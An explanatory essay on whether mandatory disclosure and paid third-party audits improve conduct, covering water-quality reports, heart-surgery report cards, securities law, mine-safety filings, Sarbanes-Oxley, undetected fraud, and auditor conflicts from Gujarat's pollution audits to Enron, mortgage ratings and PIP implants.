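How the report reached customers made little difference. In one version of the analysis, mailing added nothing and online posting helped, and in another the reverse was true. New federal requirements for the reports take effect in January 2027, according to MassDEP's *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions*, which is written for suppliers in Massachusetts. Large systems will then have to send the reports twice a year. Because the results on mailing were mixed, there is no strong reason to expect the second copy to have much effect.

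Suppliers had little commercial reason to respond. Almost every one is a local monopoly, and a customer who switches to bottled water for drinking still uses the tap for everything else. In an earlier commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suspected that suppliers were responding to political pressure. They doubted that compiling the report had taught managers anything, since suppliers already reported violations to the state. They changed their minds after seeing the national data. Baker and colleagues found no consistent difference between richer and poorer counties, or between Democratic and Republican ones, and now think it most likely that operators learned how to run their plants better. But they have no records of what operators did. Fear of embarrassment could also explain the finding, since a manager may dread a notice in the newspaper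 just as much in a poor town as in a rich one.

The weak point is again how violations were counted. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the EPA. Suppliers take their own samples, and earlier research found that some timed or chose them to avoid finding a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant going through paper files for every system. Baker and colleagues could test whether suppliers were avoiding microbe violations by adding extra chlorine, which kills microbes but risks a different violation because it leaves by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign of this, although by-product violations were too rare for a sensitive test. The main result also disappeared when they dropped the largest systems and controlled flexibly for size, which suggests that bigger suppliers with more staff accounted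 for much of the improvement.

Even so, this is the best evidence of the four that disclosure changed conduct. But the breaches reported to customers were of standards that the government could already enforce, so the evidence is about disclosure combined with a legal limit.

### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. Deaths are easy to count, hospitals perform the operation often, and the states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But the states could adjust only for what was in the records, and surgeons see things about their patients that the records leave out.

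Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients who each have a 1 per cent chance of dying and ten frail patients who each have a 20 per cent chance. On average, 2.9 of the hundred will die. If the surgeon turns the frail patients away, the expected death rate falls from 2.9 to 1 per cent without any improvement in skill. Perfect adjustment for patients' risk would remove this advantage, but if the records miss part of what makes those ten patients frail, refusing them will still tend to lower the surgeon's adjusted death rate.

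In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether surgeons were selecting healthier patients, using 1987 to 1994 records of elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Hospitals have much more choice about who gets a bypass than about who arrives with a heart attack. If bypass patients became healthier relative to heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania but not in other states, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients for bypasses.

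The records showed that this happened. The report cards also made very sick patients more likely to reach the hospitals best able to treat them. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run. This result may not hold elsewhere or later, because they studied only two states over the first few years, and better risk adjustment could weaken the incentive to refuse patients.

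Later work on Pennsylvania suggests that surgeons did more than choose their patients in response. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated surgeons' response to profit from their response to new information about how they performed compared with their peers. The response to the new information was about four times as large. Water suppliers similarly seem to have improved even though their customers could not leave.

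### Which features went with real improvement?

Disclosure ought to work best where the harm is measurable and frequent, where somebody is paying attention, and where an outsider does the measuring.

| Scheme | Can anyone measure the harm? | How frequent are the events? | Did an audience react? | Who produces the figures? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Poorly; investigators can rarely trace an illness to a restaurant | Inspections about twice a year in Los Angeles | Yes, diners | Government inspectors, who may soften their marks | Higher scores; no reliable evidence of less illness |
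| Toxics inventory | Partly; monitors cover few sites | Continuous releases | Yes, investors | The firms, often by estimate | Reported releases fell by over 40 per cent; the real fall was probably smaller |
| Water reports | Yes, against legal limits | Health violations in about 7 per cent of system-years | Little sign of it | Suppliers' own samples, reported to the state | Recorded health violations fell by about a third |
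| Surgery report cards | Yes, deaths | Every operation | Surgeons themselves; some sorting of patients | The state, from hospital records | Healthier patients chosen; worse outcomes for the sick |

The effect of disclosure was not closely related to these features. Restaurants had the most attentive customers but showed the least health benefit. The evidence of improvement was most convincing for water suppliers, whose customers could not switch. Surgery report cards had the clearest outcome and used official figures, but they did harm.

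The easiest way to improve a reported number seems to have mattered more. A restaurant could benefit from a lenient inspector, a factory could change how it estimated its pollution, and a surgeon could turn away a frail patient. A water supplier could sample selectively, but it could not choose its customers, and a breach of a legal limit left less room for interpretation than a hygiene score. Four cases are too few to prove this, especially as researchers have studied cheating more thoroughly in some than in others.

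Independent measurement affected both the results and what anyone could know about them. Without the outside inspectors in King County, people would have taken the drop in red violations to mean that kitchens were cleaner. Nobody has checked water suppliers' samples across the country in the same way, so some of their improvement may also be only apparent.

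## What does the record of financial disclosure show?

American securities law backs disclosure with checks that the toxics inventory lacks. Independent accountants audit a company's yearly accounts, a federal agency reviews what the company files, and investors who lose money on a false statement can sue. Most of the evidence on whether this works is about investors' money, but some is about injuries to miners.

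### The right to sell a bad investment

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a description of its business, finances, managers and risks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws, and made companies listed on stock exchanges keep reporting after the sale. A company may sell a poor investment if it tells the truth about it. For example, a mining company that has never found gold, and whose directors plan to spend half the proceeds on their own salaries, may offer its shares if its documents say so. The SEC can stop an offering because the documents are false or incomplete, but not because the shares are overpriced. It is also illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved of the shares.

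Some states had already chosen a stricter method. From 1911, companies that wanted to sell shares in Kansas needed permission from the state's bank commissioner, who could refuse if the terms were unfair or the shares did not promise a fair return. This practice, called merit review, is a form of licensing. The first commissioner to run it, J. N. Dolley, boasted that he had approved fewer than one application in ten. Many states copied the law, and such laws became known as blue sky laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell building lots in the sky.

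Merit review kept out some good investments along with the bad. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying into Apple's first public offering because the shares looked too risky. Opponents of merit review often cite this case, but nobody keeps a record of the swindles that state officials turned away. Agrawal (2013) compared states that adopted blue sky laws at different times and found that, after the laws passed, companies in those states paid larger dividends, raised more money from shareholders and performed better. The laws also punished fraud and licensed dealers, so merit review may not have caused these improvements. Congress ended state merit review in 1996 for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

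### Did the first federal laws help investors?

The economist George Stigler doubted that the disclosure required by the Securities Act of 1933 had helped investors. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared new industrial shares sold in 1923–28 with those sold in 1949–55, following their prices relative to the market for five years. If the Act had exposed bad investments, buyers in the later period should have done clearly better. Stigler found that buyers in both periods lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year, and he saw little sign of improvement in the later period.

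Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied in the same year, arguing that Stigler's data contained errors and that buyers in the later period had done better if they held their shares for longer. Returns on new shares also varied less after the Act. Friend and Herman counted this as a benefit because fewer buyers suffered extreme losses, but it could also mean that risky young companies had stopped selling shares to the public. The comparison spanned a depression and a world war, so it could not settle which explanation was right.

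George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange over the same years. About three-fifths of the companies had published their sales figures before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it, and the rest had not. Benston found that the law made no measurable difference to the shares of the second group. However, nearly all of the companies in that group had already published their profits, so the study mostly tested whether adding sales figures helped. Both groups also came under the Act's new rules against market manipulation, and a benefit that both received would not show up in the comparison.

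Carol Simon (1989) found that returns on untested companies' new shares sold outside New York, which had been poor, improved after the 1933 Act. Average returns on new shares listed in New York, where the exchange already demanded a good deal of information, did not change. This suggests that the law helped most where investors had known least, though the finding still relies on comparing the 1920s with the years after the crash.

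### The 1964 amendments

Congress unintentionally created a better test in 1964. Until then, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules. The Securities Acts Amendments extended the rules to any such company with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, later lowered to 500 shareholders. These companies had to register with the SEC, publish regular accounts, send shareholders detailed statements before votes, and report share dealings by insiders. Some already did the first two because they had made a large public offering since 1936, while others had to start doing all four.

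Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) compared the prices of 1,196 over-the-counter shares with those of similar companies on the New York and American exchanges, which the law did not affect. Between January 1963 and November 1965, as Congress debated and passed the law and companies began to comply, the group facing all four new duties outperformed its matched companies by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. Shareholders in that group gained between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars.

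Something else could have lifted those shares over almost three years, so the researchers also looked at the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that each company had complied. The dates varied with companies' financial years, so a single piece of market news could not explain the results. Shares rose about 3.5 per cent more than expected in those ten weeks, but showed no unusual movement in the weeks before or after.

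To explain the rise, Greenstone and colleagues use a model in which managers divert company money to themselves or to projects that shareholders do not want. In a hypothetical example, a company earns $10 a share each year, its managers waste $2, and investors want a return of 10 per cent. They will pay $80 a share, because the remaining $8 is 10 per cent of $80. If disclosure embarrasses the managers into wasting only $1, the price rises once, to $90, and new buyers again earn 10 per cent.

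A higher share price does not prove that society gained. If a dollar of the increase would otherwise have been part of the managers' pay, it only moved from managers to shareholders. If the managers would have spent it on a lavish office that they valued at 30 cents, the reform saved 70 cents of waste. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell which had happened. The law also let companies recover insiders' profits from short-term trades, so some of the benefit may have come from this restriction on conduct rather than from disclosure.

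Still, the evidence here that mandatory disclosure can change managers' behaviour is much stronger than in the earlier studies. But the change favoured shareholders, who do not always gain from safety. A manager who pays more attention to profit might close a wasteful office, but might also cut the maintenance budget.

### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010. Inspectors had issued more than 600 citations for safety violations there in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A West Virginia senator then added a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform bill before Congress at the time.

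The rule, as summarised in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), requires companies that report to the SEC to include their mines' violations, penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, when they receive certain serious orders from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). One of these is an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously hurt someone before the company can fix it.

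MSHA already published most of this information on its website, so researchers could use the rule to separate the effect of putting safety records in front of investors from the effect of making them public. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with other mines, before and after the rule. Both groups had the same inspectors and safety laws, but only owners that reported to the SEC had to repeat their mines' safety records in financial reports.

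Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked, reported in *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* that citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the affected mines, relative to the others. (In an earlier version, Christensen and colleagues put both at about 11 per cent.) Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent. The commentator Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the study covered 151 mine owners that reported to the SEC and measured citations per hour of inspection. Measuring by the hour matters because MSHA stepped up its inspections of troubled mines after the explosion, and more inspection hours would have produced more citations even at a mine that had not changed.

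Christensen and colleagues think the rule worked by making investors more aware of safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The typical fall in the share price was also 1.4 percentage points larger. Fund managers routinely read SEC filings, but they may not know that MSHA's database exists, or may find it hard to use.

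*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found no market reaction to the safety incidents in their regular reports, and none to most accidents that killed one person. This may be compatible with the evidence that investors care, since an urgent filing about one dangerous mine is easier to notice than a table in a quarterly report. But if investors ignored the tables, something else may have caused part of the improvement. Chief executives must certify their companies' regular reports, so the rule may have led some of them to look at their mines' citations for the first time. Surgeons and water suppliers also seem to have responded to disclosure without much pressure from customers.

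Disclosure appears to have reduced injuries with less lost productivity than direct enforcement. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined coal mines that received a "flagrant" violation, which can carry a penalty of about $220,000. Injuries then fell by 20 per cent and productivity by 6 per cent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Each 1 per cent reduction in injuries therefore came with a 0.3 per cent fall in productivity under enforcement, compared with about 0.07 per cent under disclosure. The comparison is rough, because mines with flagrant violations are unusually bad ones. Disclosure also depended on inspections that MSHA was already paying for, since these produced the citations that were reported.

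Christensen has since warned against relying too heavily on the result. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), he argued that companies under the rule may leave the most dangerous mines to private or foreign firms that don't report to the SEC. The injuries would then continue without appearing in any financial report. He also doubted that the SEC was the right agency to judge such matters, and thought taxes or direct rules would often be better.

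### Common injuries and rare explosions

Most mine injuries are sprains, cuts and broken bones, which happen often enough for researchers to detect a 13 per cent fall. Explosions like the one at Upper Big Branch are so rare that if a rule halved their likelihood, researchers might need decades to notice.

Gilje and Wittry's *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that pressure from investors reduces this kind of danger. It follows American coal mines over several decades as they passed between private owners and companies listed on the stock market. After a listed company took over, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 per cent, deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average, and workers produced about 13 per cent more coal an hour. Listed companies took more of the risks that would probably cause no harm but would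 occasionally kill, and no more of the risks most likely to hurt someone.

The increase in violations came entirely in years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders in a listed company cannot easily tell whether poor profits come from low prices or bad management, so its managers have a reason to raise output by taking risks that will probably not cause harm while they are in charge. Private owners know their business better and often live near the mine. Gilje and Wittry also found that when MSHA moved its inspectors farther away, violations rose only at mines owned by listed companies.

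These findings do not contradict the disclosure study. Listed companies could have been more dangerous owners to begin with and still have improved once they had to report their safety records. But a falling injury rate is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. An independent panel found that before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, BP had mistakenly taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

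### Checking the process as well as the numbers

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which draws on financial regulation for ideas about AI disclosure, notes that the Act required stricter internal controls as well as fuller reports. An internal control is a routine that prevents or catches errors and theft, such as a rule that the clerk who approves a payment cannot also send it.

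Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and to disclose any weakness that could let a serious error into the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion. The nearest equivalent for a chemical plant would be a yearly report on whether its alarms work and who can switch them off.

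Investors value information about a company's controls. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found that when auditors' opinions showed a change in the quality of those controls, the return investors demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A company that fixed its controls could therefore raise money more cheaply.

But the reports are expensive, especially for small companies. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies that needed an auditor's opinion spent an average of $2.87 million a year on section 404 before regulators simplified the rules, and $2.33 million afterward. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below a cutoff of $75 million in publicly held shares, because the smaller ones did not yet have to comply. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It made companies report profits more cautiously, but on balance it lowered the market value of small firms.

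Congress later permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit of their controls, though their managers must still report on those controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but cost them $719 million in lost earnings because some failed to find or fix their weaknesses. The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on an estimate of how many companies had problems they never disclosed. If it is even roughly right, letting companies assess themselves cost them more than it saved. Iliev's result supports the opposite conclusion, although it comes from the first years of section 404, when compliance was most expensive.

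### How much fraud goes undetected?

Counting known frauds cannot show how well these checks work, because "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught", as the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes uncaught by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after its part in the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, regulators and journalists all had strong reason to go through the old accounts carefully.

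If a share *f* of companies commit fraud, and each fraud normally has a chance *d* of being detected, then frauds normally come to light at a share *f* × *d* of companies. If the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud among Andersen's former clients, the share caught there was *f*. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*. For instance, if frauds came to light at 3 per cent of ordinary companies and 9 per cent of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one in three.

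Dyck and colleagues found that one in three frauds is detected, and the true rate is even lower if the auditors who replaced Andersen missed some. They estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is open to question given why Andersen collapsed. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later study, cites other research estimating that between 10 and 22 per cent of firms misreport each year, so the 10 per cent estimate is not an outlier. The study also puts the resulting losses in share value at between $0.83 trillion and $1.14 trillion for 2021.

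At that scale, even a weak deterrent can be worth having. Dyck and colleagues calculated that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would pay for itself if it cut fraud by a tenth. But they also estimated that companies hid two frauds in three despite yearly audits, criminal penalties and investors with money at stake, which suggests that a duty to report may not reveal most hidden dangers. A company that hides a safety problem may face none of these pressures, and outsiders may first learn of the problem from an accident.

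### What carries over to safety?

Financial disclosure has three advantages that safety disclosure often lacks. Investors can recover part of what they lose to a fraud, accountants can measure the loss in money, and the people who read the reports are the ones at risk.

Enron's shareholders and bondholders eventually won settlements of about $7.2 billion, a fraction of what they had lost. Most of the money came from banks that had dealt with Enron, since the company itself was bankrupt. Investors can also protect themselves in advance by spreading their savings over hundreds of companies, so that no single fraud ruins them. A miner can't spread the risk of an explosion in that way, and if he is killed, a settlement can't undo the loss.

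Financial reports are also easier to check because they measure money. An auditor can compare the cash in a company's accounts with its bank statements, and investors can compare one company's profit with another's. Mine citations and injuries can also be counted, which helps explain why the mine rule could work. But when a type of accident has never happened, two honest engineers may give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of a hundred, and an auditor would have no records to check them against.

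The third advantage matters most for harm to outsiders. Apart from specific items such as mine violations, American companies must disclose only "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Injuries to other people count only if they are likely to cost the company enough to matter to investors. If a company worth $1 trillion had an accident that did $500 million of damage to its neighbours, even paying in full would cost it only 0.05 per cent of its value.

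In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much financial disclosure leaves out about AI. They took 1,901 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and checked whether the companies responsible had mentioned that type of risk in their SEC filings. In half of the cases, the companies did not mention it before the incident or in their next report. Filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news. For example, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but the filings of Google's parent company named no risk of that kind.

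The test was generous, because one general sentence about a type of risk was enough to count an incident as covered. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues accepted any mention of harm from AI, 26 per cent of the incidents remained uncovered. They used language models to classify the incidents and filings, though a human coder agreed closely with the results on samples of each. The study measures what companies wrote, not how they behaved, so it cannot show whether fuller filings would have prevented any incidents.

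Fuller filings might not be more informative. The share of companies in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Cybersecurity warnings followed a similar pattern. At first, companies that warned of the risk were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed, and it became a poorer predictor of breaches.

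The mine rule avoided both problems because Congress listed the violations, orders and deaths that companies had to report, instead of letting them decide what was material or how to describe it. Government inspectors had already recorded most of these. A similar rule for another hazard would need a similar list and inspectors from outside the company.

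## Can an auditor be trusted when the audited firm pays?

Most audited firms choose and pay their own auditor. An auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news, and a reputation for leniency may attract others. The Indian state of Gujarat has run pollution audits this way since 1996, and in 2009 it let four economists change the arrangement for half of the factories in a trial. The trial gives the best evidence on how badly client payment can corrupt an audit and what a government can do about it.

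### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's more polluting factories had to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

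Engineering colleges then measured the same pollutants at the same plants. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had also reported that 73 per cent of plants were just inside the limit, while the colleges found that 19 per cent were. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

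The researchers chose 233 of 473 plants at random and changed four things about their audits. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit. College staff returned unannounced to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

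False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

Plants under the reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, a reduction that Duflo and colleagues put at 28 per cent in a summary for policymakers. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the board punished offenders, since it seldom threatened closure or cut off power unless pollution was far above the limit. The average also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers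 capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Every reformed plant received all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much the lottery, the central fund, the rechecks and the accuracy bonus each contributed. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began everywhere at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, since auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if there were no rechecks, and would still profit from a reputation for leniency if there were no lottery. The trial was too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the colleges. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

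### When does a false report pay?

Let *V* be the value of the business an auditor would lose by reporting truthfully, *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *L* what exposure would cost the auditor. A false report pays if

*V* > *q* × *L*

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million a year from a client for ten more years. A false report has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $200 million. Honesty puts $10 million at risk, while lying has an expected cost of $4 million, so the auditor lies. In Gujarat, assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a central fund removed almost all the income they risked by being honest, and rechecking their reports raised the chance of exposing a false one.

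This calculation leaves out the auditor's conscience and assumes the auditor knows the truth. Three well-known failures of private checking show how much its reliability depends on what the checker stands to lose and what the rules require it to examine.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts to check that they followed American accounting rules. Enron kept debts out of those accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as independent. One test of independence was that outsiders had at least 3 per cent of a partnership's capital at risk. A partnership called Chewco failed this test because Enron had put up cash to protect part of the outsiders' stake. Andersen accepted Chewco as independent, and later said that Enron had hidden the side agreement to provide the cash.

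Andersen also found $51 million of errors in Enron's 1997 accounts, equal to almost half of the $105 million profit that Enron reported. Enron refused to correct them. Andersen approved the accounts, reasoning that the sum was small compared with Enron's profits in a normal year.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, and $27 million of that was for work other than the audit. Andersen had also advised Enron on setting up some of the partnerships, so its auditors were checking their own firm's advice. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit.

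Still, $52 million was just over half of 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Firms leave decisions about an audit to particular people, and their incentives can differ from the firm's. An American appeals court reasoned in 1990, in a case about another audit firm, that no single client's fees could make it worthwhile for a large auditor to join in a fraud. David Duncan, the partner in charge of Enron's audit, however, stood to lose the client on which his career depended, while the damage from a scandal would fall mostly on thousands of colleagues. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The prospect of losing the whole firm had not been enough to make the people running the audit stand up to Enron.

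### Ratings of mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded each claim by its risk of default. Rules for banks and pension funds favoured or required highly rated securities, so many of the claims would have been very hard to sell without a triple-A grade.

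The rating agencies did not check whether borrowers had told the truth about their incomes or whether lenders' files were accurate. They put the banks' figures into models that relied heavily on data from years of rising house prices and underestimated how many borrowers across the country might default at the same time. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

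The bank selling the securities chose and paid the rating agency. The bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost business at once, while a lenient agency's mistakes might not appear for years. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44 per cent of the company's total revenue. The agencies also had little fear of lawsuits, because American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech.

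Some of the bad ratings were probably honest mistakes, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the agencies' commercial interests mattered too. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and that the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. But having investors pay would not have corrected a model built on the assumption that house prices would keep rising.

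### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could sell its breast implants in Europe only with a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a government. (In the United States, a public agency decides.) PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone named in its application. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, some 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants, which were unusually likely to rupture.

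TÜV Rheinland had to review the implants' design documents and PIP's quality control system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. The certifier never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which victims argued would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, examine such records or make surprise visits, unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

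TÜV Rheinland also had a commercial reason to be lenient, since PIP could have switched to any of dozens of other notified bodies. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant with dangerous flaws and found certifiers willing to help bring it to market. But the conflict of interest explains less here than it does at Enron, because there is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone, and an honest certifier that did only what the rules required could have missed it.

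PIP went bankrupt, so victims sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's federal court dismissed one woman's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

### What would make auditors more honest?

Random assignment has the best evidence behind it and directly addresses the problem of clients shopping for a lenient checker. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate new securities like those that had failed, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Random assignment would have done little to stop PIP, because any certifier could have followed the same weak rules and made the same announced visits. It also suits quick audits better than long ones. A chemist can measure a chimney's emissions in a day, but an accountant may need months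 to understand a multinational company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

Assigning auditors by lottery requires pooled fees, or at least fixed ones, because otherwise the client can still bargain over the auditor's fee. Somebody then has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip tests, as they did in Gujarat before the reform.

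Rotation looks weaker, because Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years and the audits were still largely fabricated. An auditor that has to leave one plant must find another, whose managers also prefer a lenient auditor. In the numerical example, *V* would fall from $10 million to at most $3 million if only the present client's fees counted, but a reputation for leniency also brings in new clients. Rotation does have a second advantage, because an auditor who knows that a successor will soon go through the same books has more to fear from signing false accounts. The new auditors of Andersen's former clients had this opportunity to uncover old frauds. Three former SEC chairmen recommended that American companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only that the partner in charge change. The European Union requires most listed companies to change firms,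 generally after ten years.

Rechecks work only if the auditor cannot predict them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that government-backed inspectors planned to examine, and improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. European medical device rules now require notified bodies to make surprise visits and test samples, but a manufacturer may get only one such visit in five years.

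Liability makes a false report more expensive for the checker, but the checker may then refuse to give an opinion. In 2010 Congress exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings printed in the official documents for a sale of securities. The agencies refused to allow their ratings to be printed there. Other rules required ratings in the documents for certain asset-backed securities, so sales of those securities stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce that requirement. Severe penalties are also hard to use when there are few auditors. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market's value, so a prosecutor who destroyed another large firm would leave many companies with little choice of auditor.

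### Inspecting the auditors

American audit firms used to review one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. For auditors of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards and can punish violations. It inspects audits by firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and by smaller firms at least every three years.

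Inspections seem to make investors trust accounts more. If investors believe a company's reported profits, its share price should move further when those profits are surprisingly high or low. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested this by comparing companies that came under the new inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditors and the ends of their financial years. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once the regime applied, and trading after annual reports also increased. The study measures investors' confidence, which could rise without any reduction in fraud.

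The benefits may extend to real investment. The PCAOB inspects some foreign auditors because they have other clients listed in America, so similar companies in the same country can have auditors under different levels of oversight. Shroff (2015), in *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, found that non-American companies raised more financing and invested more when their auditors came under the board's oversight. He cautioned that the effects might be smaller in the United States, where other institutions are stronger.

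The board's own figures are harder to interpret. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. For the four largest firms, this share rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it was 8 per cent. Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that Ernst & Young's share fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. They also note that inspectors select audits largely by risk, so the figures do not describe audits in general.

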